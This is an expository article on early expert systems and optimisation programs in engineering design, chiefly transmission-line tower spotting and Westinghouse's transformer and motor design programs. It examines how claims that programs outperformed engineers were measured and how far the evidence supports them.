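# Narrow expert systems in engineering design and the early record of machines outperforming humans on specific tasks

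## Expert systems, design tasks and what counts as beating an engineer

An expert system is a program that solves problems in one field using knowledge taken from human specialists and stored separately from the code that applies it. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, expert systems and some related programs took over jobs in engineering design such as sizing transformers, choosing where to put the towers of a power line, and working out which cabinets and cables a computer order needed. Builders and users of several of these programs reported that the programs matched or beat the engineers who had done the work before. Each program was narrow, meaning it could do one task or a small family of tasks. Their record is relevant to two questions that people still debate: how to tell whether a machine has outperformed a human, and what success at one task shows about general capability, which is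 the ability of one system to do many different tasks, including ones it was not built for.

### The parts of an expert system

Edward Feigenbaum, who led the early work on expert systems at Stanford, divided a specialist's knowledge into facts, which people in the field share and publish, and heuristics, the mostly private rules of good judgement that specialists seldom discuss. He held that a program's performance depends mainly on how much of this knowledge it contains and how good that knowledge is. Gevarter (1982) quotes this definition in *An Overview of Expert Systems*, a survey written for NASA, and describes three parts of an expert system. The knowledge base holds the facts and heuristics, usually as if-then rules. When a rule's conditions match the current facts, the program may carry out the rule's action. The working memory holds those current facts, including the input data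 and the program's results so far. The inference engine selects the rules that apply and carries them out.

Here is an invented example. A program designs bookshelves, and a carpenter who works in pine has supplied three rules:

- Rule 1: IF the shelf will hold books AND its thickness is unknown, THEN set the thickness to 2 cm.
- Rule 2: IF the thickness is known AND the gap between supports is more than 80 cm, THEN add a support in the middle of the gap, which halves it.
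- Rule 3: IF the thickness is known AND the gap is 80 cm or less AND the design is unfinished, THEN mark the design finished.

A customer wants a 120 cm shelf for books, with a support at each end. The inference engine compares every rule with the working memory, carries out one that matches, and starts again.

| Cycle | Matching rule | Working memory afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rule 1 | thickness 2 cm, gap 120 cm, unfinished |
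| 2 | Rule 2 | thickness 2 cm, gap 60 cm, unfinished |
| 3 | Rule 3 | thickness 2 cm, gap 60 cm, finished |
| 4 | none | no change; the program stops |

The state of the working memory, rather than a fixed sequence, determined the order of these steps, so the carpenter can add a fourth rule (say, 3 cm for books in a damp room) without rewriting the other three. A conventional program would mix knowledge of shelves with the method of using it, so changing one could disrupt the other.

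The fourth rule can conflict with Rule 1, however, because both match in the first cycle when the room is damp. If the engine applies Rule 1, the thickness is no longer unknown, so the fourth rule never applies and the shelf comes out too thin. The engine therefore needs a policy for such conflicts, and a common one is to prefer the rule with more conditions. Gevarter says only that one can "ideally" change an expert system just by adding or removing rules, and experience in design supports this caution. Tomiyama and Yoshikawa, whose work Carter (1990) reviews in *Applications and prospects for AI in mechanical engineering design*, built a rule-based system and found it too sensitive to small changes in the rules.

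The shelf program reasons from data towards a conclusion, a method called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from a goal, finds rules whose actions would achieve it, and treats their conditions as new goals. Without good heuristics, forward chaining derives every conclusion it can, whether needed or not, while backward chaining can make little progress when several goals must hold at once.

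Now suppose a customer asks for chipboard. The program still specifies 2 cm, although chipboard bends far more than pine, because the carpenter didn't think to include a condition for the material. In *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD* (1983), Stefik and de Kleer warned that expert systems could fail in surprising ways on problems slightly different from the intended ones, a weakness usually called brittleness.

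A computer scientist called a knowledge engineer watched the specialist solve sample problems, asked about each step and wrote the answers down as rules. The two then ran the program on test problems and corrected the knowledge base where the program's answers differed from the specialist's. Stefik and de Kleer estimated that this work usually took several person-years.

### Optimisation programs and computer-aided design

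An optimisation program searches possible designs for the one that scores best on a stated measure, such as cost. For the shelf, the measure might be

cost = a × t + b × n

where t is the thickness, n the number of supports, and a and b are prices. The program also needs a limit on sag. For an evenly loaded board of given width and material, sag is roughly proportional to g⁴ / t³, where g is the gap between supports. Halving the gap cuts the sag to a sixteenth; doubling the thickness cuts it only to an eighth. The program tries combinations of t and n and returns the cheapest one within the limit.

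This method uses no carpenter's rules of thumb. People use their judgement to choose the measure and limits, and the answer is "best" only by that measure. The expert system's shelf might cost more than it needs to, since none of its rules concern cost. Rules can also make a search miss good designs. Gevarter notes that a search guided by heuristics is incomplete and may fail even when a solution exists.

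Ordinary computer-aided design (CAD) leaves the decisions to the engineer. In 1990 Carter, of the turbine maker NEI Parsons, described CAD as support for drawing and for analysis, such as calculating stresses. Firms often used it only to computerise their manual methods, and although it helped draughtsmen, it gave designers little help in forming the concept to be drawn.

Early design programs often mixed these approaches. An expert system could call an ordinary stress-analysis routine, and the system's own plans, rather than an engineer at a terminal, would determine when to run it. Labels given in hindsight make the approaches even harder to tell apart. Simon (1993), in *A very early expert system*, applied the term to programs that the Westinghouse Electric Corporation was using by 1956 to design motors, generators and transformers, about a decade before anyone spoke of expert systems.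 Simon claimed that they were among the first artificial intelligence programs to do a professional task at an expert level, which would not have required a separate knowledge base.

Even people in the field were unsure what separated expert systems from conventional programs. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, asked whether a payroll program is an expert system, since it contains knowledge of accounting and tax. They answered that the difference was flexibility. A conventional payroll program only computes pay, whereas one with an explicit knowledge base could also tell an employee how two more deductions would change the tax bill. They thought it more useful to ask how well a program does on a specific set of tasks than to argue over what deserves the word "expert".

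### Kinds of design task

Design tasks differ greatly in how much is undecided at the start. In the most closed tasks, the form of the product is settled and the designer only sets the values of known parameters, such as the thickness of a shelf. In configuration tasks, the designer chooses known components and arranges them to meet every compatibility constraint. In the most open tasks, the designer has to invent a new form.

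Configuration involves choosing parts from a catalogue, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of parts. Mittal and Frayman's *Towards a Generic Model of Configuration Tasks* identifies two assumptions that keep the search manageable. The first is that the product has a functional architecture, meaning the designer knows beforehand which functions it must perform. The second is that each function has a key component. If a computer system has to print, for example, the search can begin with the printer and then add the cable and controller it needs, instead of trying every set of parts in the catalogue.

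In *An Approach to Expert Systems for Mechanical Design*, Brown and Chandrasekaran (1983) sorted design tasks into three classes by how routine the work is. Class 1 covers major inventions, the kind people found companies on. Class 2 starts from established practice but needs something new in places, as when a maker of factory sensors has to find a new way to seal the housing for an extremely hot site. In Class 3, the designer knows all the alternatives in advance. Both parameter setting and configuration can fall into this class. Class 3 work is less trivial than it sounds. Their industrial partner, AccuRay, built control systems for paper mills and foil plants, and a trained specialist had to design each system anew because no two mills were alike.

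They argued that only Class 3 suited the expert systems they knew how to build. Their worked example, a small table with a round top and a cylindrical support, shows why. One module handles the whole table and calls a second module for the top and a third for the support, each with a short list of ready-made plans. The top module uses its first plan and returns the dimensions. The support module then can't satisfy the strength and size limits together, and reports failure. The table module calls the top module again with a limit on weight, and a second, more expensive plan produces a top that the support can carry. This works only if somebody has listed the modules and their plans beforehand. In Class 2 some of the plans are missing, and in Class 1 nobody knows what the modules should be. A job can also change class halfway through, when every listed alternative fails.

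Most early programs handled closed design tasks. Transformer design and tower placement mostly involved setting values. R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to check and complete customers' computer orders, did configuration. Pride, a Xerox system for designing the paper path inside copiers, worked from a stored design plan with rules as specific as a minimum ratio between the widths of two rollers. Carter found that development had concentrated on routine design because it was the simplest and best understood kind.

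At least one program, Stanford's EURISKO, attempted invention. It searched for new three-dimensional microcircuit devices built from small cubes of material. Its first runs searched exhaustively, producing a device every 0.9 seconds, and after thousands of hours the experimenters estimated that fewer than one in a billion was good. When about a hundred heuristics guided the search, each device took about 30 seconds and one in ten was valuable, according to Stefik and de Kleer. The heuristics greatly improved on exhaustive search, but these results don't compare EURISKO with human designers, because the program itself rated each device against known ones.

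### What "outperform" can mean

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, wrote in 1980 that an expert system accumulates the knowledge of many specialists and so comes to exceed any one of them. Gevarter quoted the passage two years later and added in a footnote that not many systems yet consistently surpassed an expert, and fewer still effectively combined the knowledge of a group. Such a dispute is hard to settle partly because "surpass" has several meanings.

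A program may outperform an engineer by producing a better design on a stated measure, such as a cheaper power line that meets the same safety rules. It may also make fewer errors, work faster, or do the job at lower cost, including the cost of building and maintaining the program. Or it may be more consistent, treating like cases alike where engineers would each have a personal style. A program can have one of these advantages without the others. For example, a program that produces a mediocre design in a minute beats an engineer who takes a week over a good one, if speed is the measure. Bobrow and colleagues credit R1 with faster, more accurate and more consistent configurations than Digital's technical editors had produced, and each of these three claims needs a different kind of evidence. They also report that R1 configured over 97 percent of orders for one family of machines, which measures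 how much of the work the program handled rather than the quality of its configurations.

Some programs assisted engineers rather than competing with them. Pride's builders called it a designer's assistant and expected the engineer and program together to explore more designs in less time than either could alone. A fair test would compare engineers working with and without the program.

### Questions to ask of a claim

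The human baseline is the human performance a machine's result is compared with, so the first thing to find out is whose performance it was. Engineers usually differ in their skills, and a program could outperform some of them but not others. When the Pride team studied Xerox's paper-path designers, they found some who produced plausible designs but couldn't analyse them, others who mostly analysed their colleagues' work, and some who knew only the standard approaches.

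It also matters which cases the comparison used and who picked them. *The Problem of Evaluation*, written by the group that built MYCIN (a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections), lists nine steps in developing an expert system. The group wrote that many systems never got past the third step, in which developers run informal test cases and fix what goes wrong. Only a few had reached the fourth, a structured evaluation, and the group warned that randomly selected cases may show that a system is not performing at an expert level after all. Success on cases that the builders used for tuning is weak evidence of how a system will perform on new ones.

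Whether a machine beat an engineer also depends on who judged and by what standard. If the measure is cost or weight, anyone can check the arithmetic, though whoever chose the measure may have favoured the machine. If the standard is expert opinion, the judges' circumstances matter a good deal. The MYCIN group saw signs that judges who knew they were assessing a computer applied different, perhaps stricter, criteria, and critics objected to judges from the institution where the program was developed. The group also learned that approval ratings mean little unless human specialists take the same test, because specialists also disagree with one another.

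Finally, the consequences of errors matter. Builders who arrange their own demonstration suffer little if the program errs on a case they left out. Digital's customers paid after their machines were working, so a wrong configuration delayed payment, and the company had good reason to notice mistakes.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a current standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires much of the same information. Developers who use a human baseline must report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their scores, the test conditions and any important differences between the humans' test and the model's. Developers who have no human baseline must explain why.

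### Dates

Westinghouse was using its design programs by 1956. Feigenbaum's Heuristic Programming Project at Stanford introduced expert systems around 1965, and the MYCIN group had run about a hundred cases by 1973. Digital and Carnegie Mellon University began R1 in 1978 and tested a prototype in early 1980. SID, Digital's program for designing processor logic, dates from 1982. Brown and Chandrasekaran's table designer dates from 1983 and Pride from 1984. Expert systems boomed in the 1980s and declined in the 1990s.

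## Laying out transmission lines by computer

A high-voltage line costs millions of dollars. After planners settle its route, engineers decide where each tower will stand and how tall it will be, a job they call tower spotting. The job suited early computers because its aim is low cost, most of its rules are arithmetic, and the route survey supplies the data. Comparisons of programs with people are scarce, even though cost seems an easy measure to use, and most of them omit information a reader would need.

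### The sag template

A wire between two towers hangs in a curve very close to a parabola. If the towers hold it at equal heights, its sag at mid-span is

D = wL² / (8H)

where w is the weight of the wire per metre, L is the span (the distance between the towers) and H is the horizontal tension. Take a wire that weighs 15 newtons per metre under a tension of 25 kilonewtons. Over 300 m it sags 6.75 m, and over 400 m it sags 12 m. The span is a third longer, but the sag is more than three-quarters greater.

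Engineers used to choose tower positions with a celluloid template. *Manual Tower Spotting of Transmission Lines Design Basic and Tutorials* (2012) describes a template shaped like the hanging wire. The engineer lays it on a scale drawing of the terrain, with the curve passing through the top of the last tower placed, and slides it until the curve just keeps the required clearance above the ground. The next tower can stand where the curve comes back up to the height of an available tower. The engineer also tries to keep the spans roughly equal and to avoid abrupt changes in the height of the line.

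The same template works for long and short spans. The horizontal tension is about the same all along a section of line, so a longer span uses a longer piece of the same parabola. The template shows the wire at its hottest, usually 49 °C, because heat lengthens the wire and makes it hang lower.

Longer spans need fewer towers, but the extra sag makes each tower taller. Suppose the ground is flat, the wire must stay 8 m above it, and a tower costs $4,000 plus $1,000 for each metre of height. (These prices are invented.)

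| Span | Sag | Tower height | Cost per tower | Cost per km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 m | 3 m | 11 m | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| 300 m | 6.75 m | 14.75 m | $18,750 | $62,500 |
| 400 m | 12 m | 20 m | $24,000 | $60,000 |
| 500 m | 18.75 m | 26.75 m | $30,750 | $61,500 |

The cheapest span is 400 m, where the $12,000 spent on each tower to allow for sag equals the rest of the tower's cost. But the cost barely changes between 300 m and 500 m, so on flat ground an engineer who picks any sensible span comes within a few percent of the optimum, and a program can save little more. It can save more where the line bends or has to cross hills, rivers or roads.

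### Dynamic programming

On uneven ground there are far too many layouts to price one by one. If a route has 100 candidate sites, and each can have a short tower, a tall tower or none, there are 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Dynamic programming, a method that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds the cheapest without listing them all. The program works from one end of the line to the other. For every site and tower height, it stores the cost of the cheapest line that ends there:

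F(j, h) = c(j, h) + min F(i, g)

Here c(j, h) is the cost of a tower of height h at site j. The minimum is over every earlier tower, at site i with height g, whose wire to the new tower would meet the clearance rule.

This small example assumes flat ground and the same wire, clearance and prices as before. Five sites, A to E, lie at 0, 300, 350, 600 and 950 m. Towers are either short (15 m, $19,000) or tall (21 m, $25,000). The sag formula limits the span to 305 m between two short towers, 361 m between a short and a tall one, and 416 m between two tall ones. A and E must have short towers, and the table leaves out their cost because every layout includes them.

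| Tower | Cheapest previous tower | Cost so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B, short | A | $19,000 |
| B, tall | A | $25,000 |
| C, short | B, short | $38,000 |
| C, tall | A | $25,000 |
| D, short | B, short | $38,000 |
| D, tall | B, short | $44,000 |
| E | D, tall | $44,000 |

Reading back from E gives the answer, a short tower at B and a tall one at D. The cheapest way to reach D uses a short tower there, but the line can't continue from it to E, which is 350 m further on, because the limit between two short towers is 305 m. The program therefore needs a separate entry for each height. An engineer who made every span as long as possible would have put tall towers at C and D, for $50,000. With 100 sites and two heights, the program compares fewer than 20,000 pairs of towers.

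Real towers complicate the calculation, because each has to bear the load from the spans on both sides. Medeiros, de Queiroz and colleagues, in *Transmission towers spotting in power systems considering engineering and environmental aspects* (2021), set two limits for each type of tower. One applies to the average of the two spans, which determines the force of the wind on the wires. The other applies to the "weight span", the horizontal distance between the lowest points of the wire on either side:

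weight span = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − (H/w)(r₁/L₁ + r₂/L₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the heights of the neighbouring attachment points above this tower's own. Put a tower in a valley, with neighbours 300 m away on each side and 30 m higher. With the wire above, H/w is 1,667 m and the weight span is 300 − 333 = −33 m. A negative value means that the wires pull the tower upwards. Cold makes this worse by shortening and tightening the wire, so a program has to check for uplift at the lowest temperature and for clearance at the highest.

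With these limits, the simple table can miss a feasible line. Suppose that no tower in the example may have an average span above 320 m. The tower at D stands between spans of 300 m and 350 m, which average 325 m, so the $44,000 line is no longer allowed. The line through C, with average spans of 300 m at both towers, is feasible and costs $50,000, but the program would find no line at all because it kept only the cheapest way of reaching D. Medeiros and colleagues avoid the problem by storing the previous tower along with the current one.

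In *Optimizing routing and tower spotting of electricity transmission lines* (2019), Santos, Lima and colleagues recount Olbrycht's 1982 objection that earlier methods kept only one way back from each position and so could not guarantee the lowest cost. Olbrycht's own method also kept several next-best lines. "Optimal" in an older paper's title may therefore mean only the best layout that the program had retained.

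### The first programs

Converti, Hyland and Tickle (1962) published one of the earliest of these programs in *Optimized Transmission Tower Spotting on Digital Computer*. Popp, Dabekis and Fullerton (1963), of the engineering firm Chas. T. Main, described a program for the IBM 704 in *Electronic Computer Program Permits Optimized Spotting of Electric Transmission Towers*. Their program simulated the engineer's method by moving a mathematical template along a stored terrain profile, and sought the lowest cost per foot of line from a given set of tower types and heights. A computer can repeat that procedure more times than an engineer would want to, but imitating the template does not in itself guarantee the cheapest line.

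A few years later, in 1967, Ranyard and Wren described a dynamic programming method in *The Computer Journal*. It allowed for several tower heights and two kinds of tower. Suspension towers mainly carry the wire's weight, while anchor towers also resist its pull. According to Santos and colleagues, the method's results had little impact because the computer was too limited. Mitra and Wolfenden followed in the same journal in 1968 with a program that chose the sites and heights of suspension towers subject to a maximum span, the legal clearance and a check for uplift.

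Utilities were writing programs too. Glasson's *A dynamic programming method for the optimum positioning and selection of transmission towers* (1968) describes one from the Electricity Commission of New South Wales that chose the site, type and height of every tower on a surveyed route. The program printed a tower schedule with all the required design information, and could also draw the profile with the towers and wires in place. Beck's *Computer's Role in Transmission Line Design* (1971) describes the Chicago engineering firm Sargent & Lundy's experience with computers throughout line design, including tower spotting.

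All of these were optimisation programs. None needed a knowledge base, since the clearance rules and tower prices were already on paper.

### Comparisons with engineers' layouts

Mitra and Wolfenden reported the best-known early figure, a 7 percent saving, after testing their program on a 20-mile stretch of 400 kV line. Santos and colleagues repeat the figure but don't say who made the layout used for comparison, or whether the saving applied to the towers or to the whole line. Glasson reported that the New South Wales program produced a more economical design than the manual method, but the paper's abstract gives no amount.

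In the 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which US utilities fund, developed a spotting program called TLSPOT. The institute's magazine, EPRI Journal (1986), reported that early tests at utilities consistently gave results "equal to or better than" those of experienced specialists. It noted that the specialists' layouts varied, but did not say whose were used for comparison, how many lines were tested or how large the differences were.

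The largest claim comes from Power Line Systems, which sells the best-established line-design program in North America. The company says on its product page, *PLS-CADD*, that automatic spotting often gives designs as much as 10 percent cheaper than human ones. That is an upper figure rather than an average, and the company has a financial interest in the claim.

Two Brazilian studies give much more detail, though both concern the same 525 kV line, which runs just under 40 km from the Machadinho hydroelectric plant to Campos Novos. Santos and colleagues kept the real route and used a program to place the towers again. The new layout had four more towers than the real one (83 against 79), but its towers were shorter on average, and the towers and foundations cost 4.2 percent less. The saving fell to 1.96 percent when wires, land and other costs that the new layout did not change were included.

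Medeiros and colleagues, whose team included some of the same people, found a saving of 3.83 percent on towers and foundations. The saving came from using 36 of the cheapest suspension towers, where the designers had used 27, and fewer of the heavier types.

Both teams estimated the costs of the real line and the program's layout from the same official price list, so the estimates are comparable, but the designs are less so. The terrain data could be wrong by up to 10 m in height, which is more than the sag of the 300 m span above. Medeiros and colleagues also warn that their program examines the ground only along the line itself and could put a tower in a bad spot. On the other hand, the program chose tower heights in 5 m steps, while final designs use steps of 1 to 1.5 m, and finer steps might have saved more. The real layout may also have been partly a program's work, since engineers generally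 use software such as PLS-CADD for final designs.

*Optimal Design of Distribution Overhead Powerlines using Genetic Algorithms* (Vanderstar and Musilek, 2021) reports the closest thing to a fair contest, though on smaller lines. It compared a program called AutoDesigner with designers at ATCO Electricity, a utility in Alberta where Vanderstar worked. Surveyors had already chosen the pole sites. The program chose the height and thickness of each pole, how deep to set it, the fittings at the top, and the wire tensions. It used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a large population of candidate designs, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats. The program penalized designs that broke a rule, and the penalty for low clearance grew with the shortfall.

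| Case | Poles | Human designer | Program's cost relative to designer's | Designer's errors | Program's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | less experienced | +4.23% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | less experienced | −4.35% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 39 | among the most experienced | +0.21% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | less experienced | −0.93% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | among the most experienced | +0.31% | 0 | 0 |

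In case 1, the designer's version seems to have cost less than the program's, but only because it contained a significant error. This is a good reason to distrust any cost comparison made without checking both designs against the rules. The program's designs cost slightly more than those of the most experienced engineers. It also made three poor choices in case 4, including unnecessary anchors, but none made the design unsafe.

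Vanderstar and Musilek also explain that the program saved money in case 2 by calculating the clearance of each span and using the shortest pole that passed. The designer had specified uniformly taller poles to avoid that calculation. Designers also knew the program's other methods, such as setting a pole deeper to prevent uplift at its neighbour, but reserved these for expensive structures because the saving on an ordinary pole wasn't worth an engineer's time.

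Five cases judged by the program's developers are thin evidence, and pole sites are what tower spotting has to choose. For tower spotting, none of these sources reports a controlled comparison in which several engineers and a program lay out the same lines under the same rules for independent judges. The better-documented results suggest savings of a few percent on towers and less on the whole line. Savings that small are plausible because the cost curve is so flat near its minimum, though they can still be a lot of money on a long line.

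Savings in the engineers' time look much larger. In the early 1980s Illinois Power spent 225 working hours preparing design alternatives and costs for a 345 kV line. In 1985 it repeated the analyses in 10 hours with EPRI's software, *EPRI Journal* reported. Already knowing the project probably helped the utility the second time, but that could hardly account for the whole difference.

### Programs with specialists' knowledge

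Illinois Power used TLWorkstation, a set of 16 linked programs for designing a line from start to finish. The software mainly did optimisation and structural analysis and was not an expert system, although it appeared at the height of the expert-systems boom and took over work that utilities often sent to consultants. One program generated a tower, another calculated the stresses in it, and a third, TLOP, searched for the most economical pairing of tower and wire. Power Technologies' *TLWorkstation code*, the manual for TLOP, describes the aim as optimising a line's electrical, environmental and structural design together. The manual lists the spotting program as due in 1986, but by October of that year EPRI was planning to release it in early 1987.

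EPRI could test some of this work physically. Tornadoes had brought down 250 of Arkansas Power & Light's towers between 1975 and 1985, sometimes 20 or more in a row after one failed. John Meeker, an engineer there, modelled the towers in TLWorkstation and found a weak area that made them fail at 50 to 60 percent of their design load. EPRI's test station in Texas then pulled on a full-sized tower with the best of the modifications until it broke at 115 percent of its design load. A tower that Alabama Power had designed with the same software failed just short of its design load and passed only after engineers made one steel member a sixteenth of an inch thicker. Such tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of a design, but they measure only a tower's strength, and they compare one design with another rather than a program with an engineer.

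Real expert systems for transmission lines dealt mostly with earlier and less settled decisions. *Expert systems in transmission planning*, a 1992 review by Galiana and colleagues at McGill University and the utility Hydro-Québec, described what planners do, where stored knowledge might help them, and what research should come next. *A knowledge-based system for the structural design of high-voltage lines*, by Picard, Galiana and McGillis (1999), described a system for preliminary design. It combined rules from recognised experts on tower structures with a database of tower shapes, and estimated a line's cost per kilometre from its voltage and surroundings. Existing tower programs needed too much detail for a planner who only wanted to compare several options.

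Atanackovic's 1996 McGill thesis, *Intelligent Power System Design*, gave a different reason for storing specialists' knowledge. Power systems were growing slowly, experienced designers were retiring, and much of what they knew was not written down anywhere accessible. Preserving that knowledge is a reasonable goal even if the program never outperforms the designers. Atanackovic planned a family of programs called PSIDE, including one for transmission between two points and another, TRANSEPT, for preliminary line design, but the thesis fully developed and tested only the substation module.

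Expert systems could also sit on top of conventional software. *Expert system for first order inelastic analysis of transmission towers*, from the Bonneville Power Administration (a US federal power agency) and Portland State University, describes one that helped structural engineers analyse steel lattice towers.

### Choosing the corridor

Tower spotting starts from a route, and choosing the route is a much less clear-cut problem. Evans (1984), in *Computer Assisted Transmission Line Corridor and Route Planning*, recounts that engineers once treated the choice as routine and based it almost entirely on engineering cost. Later, planners also had to consider wildlife, farming, views and nearby residents. They drew each concern on a transparent map, stacked the maps and looked for a way through. Computer programs replaced these overlays with a grid, giving each cell of land a score for each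 concern.

To combine the scores, somebody has to decide how much each concern matters. A northern corridor might cross 2 km of wetland and pass 5 houses, while a southern one crosses no wetland but passes 20 houses. At 10 points per kilometre of wetland and 1 point per house, the north scores 25 and the south 20, so the south wins with the lower score. At 5 points per kilometre of wetland, the north scores 15 and wins. Evans notes that the weights might come from a team of specialists, public agencies, the public, or all three.

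The ten systems that Evans profiled handled this in different ways. One assigned ugliness an "aesthetic penalty cost". Others only mapped land cover or simulated how the towers would look, and in several cases planners still drew the corridors by hand. Evans credited computers with handling large amounts of spatial information more precisely, quickly and cheaply, but this was not a claim that they found better routes. *A computer-assisted technique for planning minimum impact transmission right of way routes* (1976), from Virginia Tech, was more ambitious and looked for routes that would tend to minimise the overall harm to society. People would have to agree on how to measure that harm before they could say that such a program had beaten a planner.

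Some designers handled part of the value question by setting fixed limits. A routing system in the proceedings of the *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B4)*, a mapping conference, stored codes for places that a line had to pass through or avoid, including towns, temples and national parks. It sorted the terrain into 15 types and then looked mainly for the route with the lightest towers. This gives a clear answer once someone has decided which places belong on the list. *GIS Spatial Analysis Applied to Electric Line Routing Optimization* (Monteiro, Ramírez-Rosado and colleagues, 2005) used dynamic programming to choose the route, combining environmental restrictions with the costs of building, operating and maintaining the line.

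When Santos and colleagues let their software choose the route of the Brazilian line as well as the towers, the estimated saving on the whole line rose from 1.96 to 14 percent. The new route was nearly 3 km shorter, partly because it crossed reservoirs that the original designers had gone around. The real line also makes a detour near the Campos Novos substation that nothing in the cost map explains, and the researchers suggest that a dispute with a landowner may have caused it. If so, some of the 14 percent reflects an obstacle that the program had no data about, and the designers may have known why they couldn't use the cheaper route.

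### How much tower spotting was still manual in 1993

Zheng (1993) stated in *The application of dynamic programming theory for optimization of transmission line tower spotting* that until then "all tower siting has been done by hand", and that no designer could pick the best plan out of thousands. The first claim was wrong, because the IBM 704 program was 30 years old by then, the New South Wales program was 25, and utilities had tested TLSPOT in the 1980s. Senouci (1991), in the University of Wisconsin thesis *Optimum spotting and selection of power line structures*, had already set out to improve on existing automated methods, with better checks on the strength of the structures.

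Zheng worked at the Northeast Electric Power Design Institute in Changchun, China, and the statement may well have been true there, or of Chinese practice more widely. A published program is also poor evidence that many engineers used it. In 1986, nearly two decades after the dynamic-programming papers, *EPRI Journal* wrote that until recently utilities had been unable to tell whether a layout was truly optimal. Many American engineers were probably still spotting towers by hand in the 1980s. Other design programs were also adopted slowly and unevenly.

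### Current practice

Automatic spotting is now an ordinary feature of commercial software. PLS-CADD users can place towers with a mouse or ask the program for the cheapest layout within their constraints. Bentley Systems, which now owns the program, says in *How engineers optimize overhead lines* that designs that once took weeks now take hours, and that engineers review the result, adjust it if necessary and approve it. The company still teaches the procedure to users, for instance in the handout *Optimum Spotting* (2026).

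The cheapest layout on paper isn't always the best one to build. South Africa needs many new lines quickly and is short of experienced designers and builders. In *Designing for delivery*, Chetty, Pillay and Puza (2026) ran nine simulations, combining three kinds of terrain with three ways of spotting towers: using a single standard height, optimising every site, and choosing from a short list of heights and types. On flat ground the standard towers needed only slightly more steel, and a modest discount for making them in bulk could cover the difference. The short list worked best on moderate slopes. In rugged country only full optimisation made sense, because no realistic discount could pay for the extra steel standard towers required. An optimisation program that counts only steel would leave out the time that standard parts save in the factory and on site.

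Newer tools come with similar claims. Eurelectric's *Enline transmission routing optimiser* describes AI software that evaluates routes and tower positions from satellite images. It reports total savings of 5 to 15 percent, and the removal of eight towers in a pilot on an 80 km line. The document is promotional, and the number of towers removed is a poor guide to cost, since the Brazilian programs saved money by adding towers.

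Other programs redesign the tower itself. ENR's *Homegrown transmission tower design tool cuts cost* describes one written by David Hesse, a structural engineer at the Bonneville Power Administration. It could compare dozens of structural options in a day, which had taken months by hand. The agency expected lighter towers to save $11 million on a $250 million line.

Current proposals for AI-aided tower design would automate more of this work. The software would start with a dense mesh of possible steel members and remove those the tower doesn't need. A neural network trained on earlier structural calculations would estimate in milliseconds what a full analysis takes minutes to compute. Proponents expect towers to weigh 10 to 15 percent less, a forecast that full-scale tests like those in Texas could check. Proponents would leave judgements about the site to engineers. They also hope, as Atanackovic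 did in 1996, that the software will preserve what senior engineers know before they retire.

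## Machine designs scored against engineers' designs

A program's tower layout and an engineer's can be compared by cost. Transformers can be compared by their losses and price, adder circuits by their delay, and antennas by their signal strength in each direction. Westinghouse, Digital, NASA and Google all used design programs on real products that could be scored in this way. How carefully the results were compared with engineers' work varies widely. Westinghouse published no comparison for its transformers, while researchers have argued for years over Google's chip layouts.

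### Transformers and motors

The Westinghouse programs that Simon later called early expert systems designed large transformers and induction motors. Marshall Middleton of the company's analytical department explained them in its engineering magazine (Westinghouse, 1956). Engineers had used smaller computers for years, but only to analyse one component at a time. A generator designer might use one to calculate the speed at which the rotor would vibrate dangerously, then adjust the design by hand. By 1956 the company had computers that could hold the whole design procedure. It used them for transformers of 750 to 20,000 kilovolt-amperes and motors of 200 to 2,000 horsepower.

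The transformer program had 16 subroutines. It chose a core size with formulas that engineers had fitted to earlier models, and added high-voltage and low-voltage windings. It then checked whether the insulation would survive a voltage surge, how much power the iron and copper would waste, and whether the impedance (which limits the current in a short circuit) was right. When a check failed, the program changed whichever quantity the engineers had specified, for instance by thickening the wire to cut the copper loss, and tried again. If the impedance was wrong, the program could have to start again with a new core. It calculated cooling, weight and cost only after the design had passed.

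The motor program began with a rough measure of size, diameter squared times length, which it estimated from the horsepower and maximum torque. As an invented example, suppose this comes to 6,000 cubic inches, and the smallest frame has a diameter of 15 inches and takes rotors up to 20 inches long. The rotor would have to be 6,000 / 15² = 26.7 inches long, so the program rejects that frame and tries the next, with a diameter of 18 inches. This needs a length of 18.5 inches, which fits. The program then lengthens the rotor in small steps until it can start without overheating, and searches for a magnetic flux density that meets all the performance guarantees. If there is none, it adds length and repeats the search.

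As Middleton described them, both programs stopped at a design that met the guarantees without searching for the cheapest one. Middleton did expect computers to calculate many variations and pick the best. According to the article, designs that took days, weeks or even months would soon take minutes, with "tremendous improvements" in quality. The article doesn't compare the program's transformer with an engineer's, or give any figures for cost or losses.

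Some of the gain may have come from preparing the program rather than from the computer. Before anyone could program a design, an engineer had to write down every equation, curve and decision in order, including what to change when a trial design failed. Middleton wrote that this took all the engineer's ingenuity and an extensive study of the design process. Such a study can improve designs by itself. Suppose one engineer responds to excess copper loss by thickening the high-voltage wire and another by thickening the low-voltage wire. To write the rule, they have to find out which works better, and both can then use the answer when designing with a slide rule.

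A fair test would have had engineers follow the written procedure without a computer. Westinghouse doesn't report such a test, and neither does *Synthesis of Induction Motor Designs on a Digital Computer* (Veinott, 1960). Veinott's program was in daily use and left more to the engineer, who specified the performance and the magnetic cores. The computer then developed the most satisfactory winding it could within those limits and predicted the motor's performance. The prediction came from a standard method of design analysis, so it couldn't reveal an error in that method.

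The time savings must have come mostly from the machine, because the procedure is trial and error and a computer runs each trial far faster than a person. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement in quality came from the machine. Neither source measured that improvement, so it may have been small.

### SID and the VAX 9000

Digital's VAX 9000, a large computer with 700,000 logic gates, had a design six times as complex as its predecessor's. An expert system called SID (System for Integral Design) produced most of the gates, and people have often credited it with outperforming the designers whose knowledge it used. *Synthesis in the CAD System Used to Design the VAX 9000 System* (1990), by project members Hooper and Eck, is the best account.

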